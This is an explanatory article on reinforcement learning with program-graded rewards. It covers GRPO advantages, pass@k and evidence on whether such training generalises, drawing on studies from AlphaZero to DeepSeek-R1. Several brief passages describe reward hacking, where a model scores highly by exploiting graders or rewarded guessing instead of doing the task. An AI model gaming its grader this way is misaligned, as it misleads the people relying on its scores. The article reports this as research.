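# Reinforcement learning on narrow, gradable tasks and the uneven abilities of frontier language models

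## How models are trained on tasks that a program can grade

A large language model is a computer system that produces text piece by piece. AI companies build these models in stages. In one of the later stages, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. This stage uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the training software adjusts it after each round to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score that a program computes, for instance by running a test or comparing an answer with the known one, is called a verifiable reward.

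Models trained this way surpass almost all people at some of the tasks that programs can grade, but they remain unreliable at other tasks that people find easier. Researchers disagree about whether training on such a narrow range of problems also makes a model better at work outside that range, partly because of how the training works and partly because they mean different things by "outside".

### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

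Training starts with text prediction. Software cuts a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise this probability for real text. The resulting model continues documents well but is poor at answering requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a model at this stage may follow with the same question about Germany. Researchers call a model that has not yet had the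 training they are discussing a base model, and they usually mean one that has only been trained to predict text.

Developers typically do supervised fine-tuning (SFT) next, in which they collect questions with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. As before, training makes each token of the example answer a little more probable at that position. Many developers also add mid-training, a round of training on selected data, between general text prediction and RL. Both methods need text to imitate, which a person or another model has to write.

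RL requires only a score for each attempt the model makes. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and the score comes from a grader, which may be a program, a rubric, another model or a person. Lambert gives very simple examples of program graders. In one, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 and puts its final answer in a marked box. A line of code reads the box and gives a reward of 1 if the number is 77 and 0 otherwise. In another, the model is asked to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number (each is the sum of the two before it). The grader runs the function for n = 0, 1 and 10 and gives a reward of 1 if all three results are right.

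No program exists to grade how clearly an answer explains an economic concept. For such requests, developers collect pairs of answers with judgements of which is better, and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to give any new answer a numerical score. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a Chinese company's account of how it trained one of its models, reports using programmed rules for reasoning problems in mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. The company did not use reward models for the reasoning problems because such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model being trained comes to score highly by some route other than doing the task well. Programmed graders are harder to exploit in this way, but it can still happen.

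### The parts of an environment

An environment consists of a set of tasks, the tools and observations the model uses to work on them, and a grader that scores the model's work. Each task is an instruction to achieve something. Tools let the model act, such as by running a command or clicking a button. Observations are what it gets back, such as an error message or the next page of a website. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe the following kinds of environments.

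| Task | Tools | Observations | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a mathematics problem | Usually none | The problem itself | Compares the final answer with the known one |
| Fix a bug in a software project | An operating system in which to edit and run code | Files and the output of commands | Runs the project's tests |
| Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates on a copy of a rental website | Clicking and typing | A structured description of each page | Checks the final answer |
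| Build a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program | Spreadsheet functions | The contents of the sheet | Compares the result with a reference solution |

Barber and Denain treat the grader as part of the task, whereas traditional RL terminology counts the reward as part of the environment. The broader sense of "environment", which includes the grader, is more useful for studying generalisation, because a model can be given a familiar task with an unfamiliar grader, and its training may have fitted it to the old one.

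The mathematics problem ends after one answer, but the other three tasks take many steps. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) represents a many-step rollout as a sequence of states, actions and rewards. At each step, the model receives the state of the environment, acts, and receives a reward and the next state. In practice, the environment often gives only one signal, success or failure, at the end. A method that works for one-answer problems then also works for many-step tasks with almost no change.

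### One training step

The method is usually Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, or a variant of it. ("Policy" is the RL term for a rule for choosing actions; here the policy is the language model.) In each training step, the model attempts each question several times. The attempts differ because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the main run that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts, or rollouts, at each, for a total of 512.

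The grader then scores each rollout, and the software works out the rollout's advantage, which expresses how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

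The software then updates the parameters. For each token in a rollout, it calculates which direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable, and multiplies this direction by the advantage. Tokens from the two correct attempts therefore become more likely and tokens from the six wrong ones less likely. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so a false start in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the line that corrects it. The average effect on the two differs only over many rollouts, because false starts appear more often in failed attempts.

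Two methods keep the change small. Clipping stops training from moving a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance in the intended direction. The other method is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, although Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. The software then samples new attempts from the changed model and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times.

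When rewards are 0 or 1, the advantage simplifies to √(wrong/correct) for a correct attempt and −√(correct/wrong) for a wrong one, where "wrong" and "correct" are the numbers of wrong and correct attempts in the group (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*). With 6 wrong and 2 correct, each correct attempt gets √3, the same 1.73 as before. A single success among eight attempts would get 2.65, and four successes would get 1 each, so a correct attempt has a larger advantage when successes are rarer. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero. In the example, the two advantages of 1.73 cancel the six of −0.58, apart from rounding.

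How strongly rare successes affect training is a design choice. One variant leaves out the division by s, which would make the advantages in the example +0.75 and −0.25. According to Lambert, dividing by s inflates the weight of questions on which nearly all attempts get the same grade, but leaving it out weakens the signal from hard questions that the model has only just begun to solve.

### Where the score gives no guidance

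If all 8 attempts succeed or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean (1 or 0, respectively). The numerator of the formula is then zero for every rollout, and the question contributes nothing to the update apart from any drift penalty. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model therefore gets no better at a very hard problem from eight failed attempts, even if one was nearly correct.

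The chance of such an empty group depends on how often the model solves the problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts is all right or all wrong with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. For groups of 8, this is under 1% when p is one half and about 92% when p is one in a hundred. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on sorting training problems by difficulty, calculates that at least 83.2% of groups carry a signal when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) uses the product p(1 − p) to measure how much a model can learn from a problem; it is highest for problems that the model solves half the time. Lambert reports that many developers therefore filter problems before training, keeping only those that the initial model solves in 20 to 80% of attempts.

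RL of this kind has to start from correct answers that the model already produces occasionally. Sampling more answers per problem helps, as does practice on easier problems, which may later bring a hard one within reach. SFT and mid-training can give the model a starting level of ability. But RL still depends on existing successes, which is one reason people dispute whether it adds ability or only makes existing answers more likely.

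That dispute relies on a statistic called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it from n attempts, of which c are correct, as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. For the 8 attempts with 2 correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, comes to 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

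The score can also misrepresent the quality of the work, because the reward depends only on what the grader checks. In DeepSeek's run, the programmed rules checked the final answer and whether the reasoning stood between the prescribed markers, but not the reasoning itself. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random will get 2 of 8 attempts right on average. When it does, each correct guess receives an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct answer reached by careful derivation would have received. Wang and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing wherever the set of possible answers is small.

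In Lambert's Fibonacci example, the sample answer computes each number by calling itself twice, and it passes all three tests. For n = 50, it would make about 40 billion calls, while a version that stores earlier results needs about fifty additions. The tests stop at n = 10, so both versions receive a reward of 1, and the reward does not favour the more efficient one. A grader could include a time limit, but it is harder to test whether other programmers can read and maintain the code. A change that passes its tests may therefore still not be mergeable (acceptable to a project's maintainer without further work).

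### What counts as generalisation

Developers train models on competition problems in the hope of improving their performance on other tasks. Transfer is a change, either a gain or a loss, that training causes in performance on tasks it did not include. To detect it, researchers have to test the same model before and after the training, since a high score alone may reflect what the base model could already do.

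How far the new tasks lie from the old ones matters a great deal, and three distances are worth keeping apart:

- **New tasks in the same environment.** The model trains on some bugs in a collection of software projects and then faces other bugs from that collection, with the same tools and the same kind of tests.
- **New environments of a similar kind.** A model that practised on one online shop has to buy something from another, where the pages and the buttons differ but the job is much the same.
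- **Different subjects.** Training on shopping, or on mathematics, precedes a test on something with other goals and other standards of success, such as legal advice.

A held-out environment is one that developers use for testing and never for training. Success there is evidence about only the two longer distances, and how much evidence it provides about different subjects depends on how similar the training and test environments are.

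Disputes about whether RL "generalises" often arise because people mean different distances from the training tasks. The same model may solve competition problems it has never seen and be no better at negotiating a contract, so someone who says it generalises and someone who says it doesn't can both be right. Liu and colleagues observe that much of the published evidence for generalisation from RL concerns what they call in-domain tests, but they use the term in two ways. Their introduction counts a move from Amazon to eBay as in-domain, while their formal definition reserves the label for unseen tasks within a single environment. Lambert writes that improvements carry over to new questions and to "(some) domains" absent from the training, and most of the argument is about how wide a range of domains that includes.

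If transfer to distant subjects is weak, a model trained heavily on a few subjects should end up with uneven abilities. This unevenness is usually called jaggedness or spikiness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to people. The paper expresses a model's result on each task as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, caps the extreme values, and takes the spread of these numbers across tasks. A model that beat people by the same margin on every task would have a jaggedness of zero. Weak transfer is only one possible cause of high jaggedness, since a model may also have been uneven before any RL began.

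## From game-playing agents to reasoning models, up to early 2025

By the end of the 2010s, RL had produced programs that played chess and Go better than any human, but each could play only the game it had trained on. Researchers at the time considered transfer to new tasks one of the main unsolved problems of RL. Language models later gave researchers more reason for hope, and by January 2025 the first experiments seemed to partly support that hope.

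### Superhuman at one game at a time

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned board games by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no examples of human play. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the final result, v. A search program uses both to explore promising continuations, and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The game then ends with a result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

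l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search found, and the third penalises large parameter values. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better targets.

Starting from random parameters, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The same algorithm, with almost the same settings, also beat Elmo, a champion shogi (Japanese chess) program, and a version of DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, that had trained for three days. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random parameters each time, so only the training method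 carried over from chess to Go.

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learned to play without being given the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict the consequences of its moves, so that it could search ahead using these predictions instead of a simulator. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and achieved a record median score of 2,041% across 57 Atari video games, on a scale where human testers score 100%.

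Each of the 57 games again had its own training run. MIT Technology Review reported that Agent57, another DeepMind program for the Atari games, could learn any of the 57 but had to retrain for each. DeepMind's own *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) described AlphaZero as unable to move to another game without fresh training.

### How many levels an agent needs

A less ambitious test is whether an agent can handle a new level of a game it already plays. Most RL benchmarks of the time could not measure this, because researchers trained and tested agents on the same levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built a game called CoinRun for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) so that they could train agents on some levels and test them on others. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach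 a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically endless.

The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. The table gives the percentage of levels that a simple three-layer network and a deeper one solved, averaged over five repetitions.

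| Training levels | Three-layer network, practised levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, practised levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

After training on 100 levels, both agents were almost perfect on those levels but failed a third of the time on new ones. The deeper network needed several thousand training levels to nearly close this gap, and the simpler one needed about 16,000. A maze game required even more. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 training mazes.

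With 500 training levels, the deeper network did ten points better on new levels. Several standard precautions against memorisation also helped, such as covering random patches of the screen with coloured blocks, but forcing the agent to take occasional random actions helped more than any of them.

In a follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested whether the finding was specific to CoinRun. They introduced Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels, and trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number also improved scores on the training levels themselves. The researchers attribute this to the easy levels in a large set, where agents learn skills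 that help with the harder ones.

The researchers also had the agent play the same levels in the same order every time, moving on when it completed one and starting over when it failed. It became competent at the first several levels of most games. When the researchers then shuffled the order and drew new levels, its scores showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This set-up approximates how researchers trained agents on Atari, so a very high Atari score such as MuZero's is weak evidence of general skill, even at that one game.

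People concluded that the variety of the training environments determines how well skills transfer. CoinRun and Procgen support this only for transfer to new levels of the same game, with the same goal and controls. Each agent trained on one game, and nobody tested whether an agent trained on mazes had an advantage at CoinRun.

In 2021, DeepMind trained agents on varied games as well as varied levels. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a simulated three-dimensional world in which software generates the terrain, the objects and the goals. According to *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a summary for non-specialists, the resulting agents could play games as complex as hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having trained on them. All these games took place in one kind of world. Researchers have since studied the role of variety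 in training language models that act in software environments.

### What language models changed

The game-playing agents started from random parameters. A CoinRun agent had to learn everything about coins and obstacles from its training levels, so it needed thousands of them. A base language model has already learned from a large body of text on most subjects people write about, so RL might only have to teach it to use that knowledge. A chess network has no way to express a move in Go, whereas a language model reads and writes text for every task, so a single model can at least attempt them all.

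In *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview with three researchers, Sequoia Capital called the combination of language models with the kind of RL used for Go "a holy grail" for many leading laboratories. DeepSeek later explained the reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its base model had seen much mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions, and RL could pick out the good ones and make them more likely. The company thought this required hard questions, a reliable grader and enough computing power.

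This suggested wide transfer because RL on mathematics might, for example, train a model to check its work before answering. Checking is also useful in law and medicine, and the model already has some knowledge of both. But RL rewards checking only on the problems in the training set, and a model might learn to do it only there.

### OpenAI's o1

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with large-scale RL to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's earlier general-purpose model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question competition for strong high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. On the competitive programming site Codeforces, o1 would have ranked above 89% of human competitors, while GPT-4o would have ranked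 above 11%. o1's accuracy rose steadily with more RL and with more computation spent on each question.

The gains extended beyond these two fields. o1 outscored GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. It also surpassed experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, but its lead over GPT-4o varied widely by subject. GPT-4o scored 59.5% in physics, 40.2% in chemistry and 61.6% in biology, while o1 scored 92.8%, 64.7% and only 69.2%, respectively.

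It is hard to tell from these numbers how much the training transferred. OpenAI did not list the tasks it trained o1 on, so a gain in chemistry may have come from training on chemistry. It also did not report scores for the same model immediately before and after RL, so the two models it compared may differ in other ways.

OpenAI also compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, an early version of o1, without using an answer key. Human evaluators saw anonymous responses to difficult open-ended requests, one from each model, and voted for the one they preferred. They favoured o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model was not suited to every use. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news report on the release, people preferred GPT-4o's responses to requests for personal writing.

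The advantage was largest where answers can be checked and absent in at least one kind of writing. This fits the view that gains from RL on gradable tasks transfer only partly to other tasks, but a preference vote is an imperfect test of that view. People may judge a personal letter by its tone, which longer reasoning may do little to improve even if the model has become more capable in general.

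### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Four months later, DeepSeek published much more about its own training, including an experiment that isolated the effect of RL. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL with programmed graders to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first.

The reasoning problems in DeepSeek's RL data included about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming competition problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The company left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It gave the model a short instruction to reason first and then answer, and trained it for 10,400 steps.

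Over the run, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

Responses had grown longer throughout training, although length was not rewarded. The model increasingly checked intermediate results, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. In one example, an intermediate version stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait.", described an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek found that the use of "wait" in such passages rose abruptly during training.

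The graders did not check the reasoning, so they did not reward these habits directly. Training probably reinforced them because the model was more likely to reach a correct answer in attempts where it caught an error. The base model may have already learned some of these habits from its training data. DeepSeek states that this data included a significant volume of worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

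R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single response, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek also described the model's performance in writing and open-ended question answering as limited, which it attributed to the narrow focus of the RL.

DeepSeek-R1, the model DeepSeek built for release, provides better evidence on that point because the company tested it after every stage of training. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied RL on reasoning tasks, with a small extra reward for keeping to one language. The test scores therefore allow a comparison of the same model before and after that RL stage.

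| Test | What it measures | Before reasoning RL | After reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| IF-Eval | Following exact instructions | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Preference for its answers to general requests | 50.1 | 55.8 |
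| ArenaHard | Preference for its answers to difficult requests | 77.0 | 73.2 |

Performance on mathematics, programming and exam questions improved, as expected from the training data. The rise on SimpleQA is more surprising, since the four kinds of training task did not include recalling facts. Instruction-following did not change, and scores rose on one of the two preference tests and fell on the other. DeepSeek concluded that reasoning RL had a limited effect on the kind of quality that users' preferences reflect.

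That quality improved sharply once DeepSeek trained for it. A later stage of RL added general requests, scored by reward models, and raised the model's scores from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard. Part of the ArenaHard gain may come from learning to suit that test's style of grading, because DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on comparisons that another of its models had made using ArenaHard's prompt format.

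### Changing the rules after training

In the same month, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared RL directly with supervised fine-tuning. Its title became a common summary of the case for RL. The researchers used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a fairly small model from Meta that accepts images as well as text, and two tasks whose rules they could alter.

In the card game, the model receives four cards and must use each card's value once in a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every deal contained at least one of them. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and "southeast", then had to use relative ones such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. Each task had a text-only version and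 a version with images.

The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to answer in the right format. From that starting point, they continued with either RL or more fine-tuning on expert answers, using the same amount of computing power for both. They also ran a visual test in which the rules stayed the same. The model was trained on black cards and tested on red ones, or trained on routes in New York and tested on a benchmark of routes in nine cities.

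| Change at test time | Starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved performance in all six tests, while fine-tuning reduced it. Fine-tuning on attempts that included mistakes and corrections did not help either. In the card game with images, RL also made the model better at recognising the cards, while more fine-tuning made it worse.

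RL and fine-tuning clearly moved performance in opposite directions, but much of the gap between them comes from the decline under fine-tuning. With new card values, RL added only three or four points, and the model still failed about 85% of the deals. The percentages for direction words measure single steps, and a route takes many. With images and the new direction words, neither method got the model through more than 1% of whole routes. The most impressive result, a rise from 16.7% to 77.8% in other cities, comes from a benchmark of just 18 routes, so the model went from completing 3 routes to completing 14.

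RL's advantage also depended on the set-up. In the card game, the model could try up to five times, and a checking program told it after each try whether it had failed. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of tries in the text version, the gain under the new rule was 0.5 points with one try and 6 points with ten. RL failed altogether when they skipped the initial fine-tuning, because the model's rambling answers gave the grader nothing to score. RL also did not repair a model that had already been fine-tuned too far. The fine-tuning in the main comparison used a single expert answer per problem, but there are other ways to do it, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that imitating another model's answers can match or surpass RL in some cases.

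The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about distant transfer, because the prompt stated the new rule in plain words. A model told that "J, Q and K count as 11, 12 and 13" has to apply a different instruction from the one it practised with, and the RL-trained model did this better than the fine-tuned one. But it did not have to work out an unfamiliar rule for itself, and the goal, answer format and checking program stayed the same. The transfer is about as distant as a new level of CoinRun. Chu and colleagues trained and tested on each task separately, so their results do not show whether practice at the card game would make a model better at finding its way through a city, let alone at work that has no checking program.

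## Whether the training adds ability or makes existing answers more likely

A steep rise in test scores during RL, like the one DeepSeek measured, has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may already have been able to solve them occasionally, and training only made its correct answers more frequent. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and researchers have disputed it since. If the second explanation is right, RL on mathematics can only bring out abilities the model already gained from other training, which would limit how far the benefits can spread.

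### Many attempts instead of one

Giving the base and trained models many attempts at each problem helps to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After RL, it solves one in 90% of its attempts and the other in none, so its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of solving any given one at least once, while the trained model still solves only one.

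| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The base model begins to solve more problems than the trained model once each gets fourteen attempts per problem. If training had taught the model to solve new problems without losing the ability to solve old ones, it would have stayed ahead at any number of attempts.

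Yue and colleagues plotted such curves for real models using the standard pass@k estimator. For each problem, they sampled as many attempts as the largest k on the curve, usually between 128 and 1,024. At that largest k, a problem counts as fully solved if even one attempt is correct. If 1 of 256 attempts is correct, for example, the estimate is 0.5 for k = 128 and 1 for k = 256.

The mathematics experiments compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with versions trained with RL on two collections of mathematics problems. The largest model had 32 billion parameters. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models scored higher on all six. The base models overtook them when k, the number of attempts, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the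 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two other RL-trained models, chosen for their strength on AIME 2024, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and also lost the lead. The pattern was the same on programming tests and on mathematics problems with images.

The RL-trained models also solved almost no problems that their base models had not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

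Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, and found them about as predictable as the base model's own more typical answers. They concluded that RL had introduced no new ways of reasoning. The predictability test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, so it is much weaker evidence than the curves.

In another experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several stages. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

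| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

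Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy on the training problems kept climbing, but on new problems from the same source, accuracy rose by only three points and pass@256 fell by more than four. The early losses in pass@256 were tiny, and on MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, it was at first slightly higher than before training. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms. All six beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and one, Reinforce++, was marginally ahead on all three sets. So the experiments show very little growth in the range of problems the model can solve, and any shrinkage depends on the benchmark and the length of training.

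By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed clearly above its base model along the whole curve. Unlike RL, imitation can expose a model to solutions that it would never have produced itself.

### How training can lose a solution

RL can reinforce only what the model samples, so a method that the model never tries never earns a reward.

AlphaZero also learned only from its own games, yet it far surpassed the random play it started from. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference between AlphaZero and language models to the number of possible outputs, which is vastly larger in language than in Go. A language model that departs far from its base model's patterns mostly writes nonsense and gets no reward, so training keeps it close to what the base model already does.

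This explains why the model doesn't improve on some problems, but not why it gets worse on others. It can get worse because each update changes parameters that it uses for every problem. When an approach works on many training problems, the model becomes more likely to use it everywhere, including on problems that only a rarer approach can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the fall in pass@k to problems that the base model solved only occasionally. The paper proposes a training method that preserves the model's ability to solve these problems, and most of the method's advantage came from doing so. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

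In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of ordinary training can raise pass@256. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. More training on that problem makes the right answer more frequent and the model's answers less varied, but it cannot noticeably raise pass@256. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over the same problems, the share it solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

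They argue that a fall in the total number of problems solved can therefore hide real gains. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others stopped being solved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. GRPO gets no signal from such problems because it subtracts the group's average score. Here a wrong answer scored −1, so if the software did not subtract the average, eight failures would still make those eight answers less likely and others more likely.

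These results show that a lower pass@256 after training doesn't rule out new solutions, but they leave open whether the model could have solved the same problems before training if given more attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

### Random and wrong rewards

If RL mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent, it might work even with a faulty grader. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They kept the training problems and the GRPO method the same and changed only what earned a reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH500.

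| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the prescribed box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones, but they rarely helped models outside the Qwen family. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards. OLMo2 improved substantially only when the rewards were correct.

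Shao and colleagues attributed much of the improvement to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before RL. In 65% of its answers, the model wrote a Python program and then predicted its output, without being able to run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. On average across the different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

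The researchers got much of the gain without training. When they made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no habit of using Python, from 36.8% to 15.2%. A random reward can therefore help a model only if the approach it already uses most often works well.

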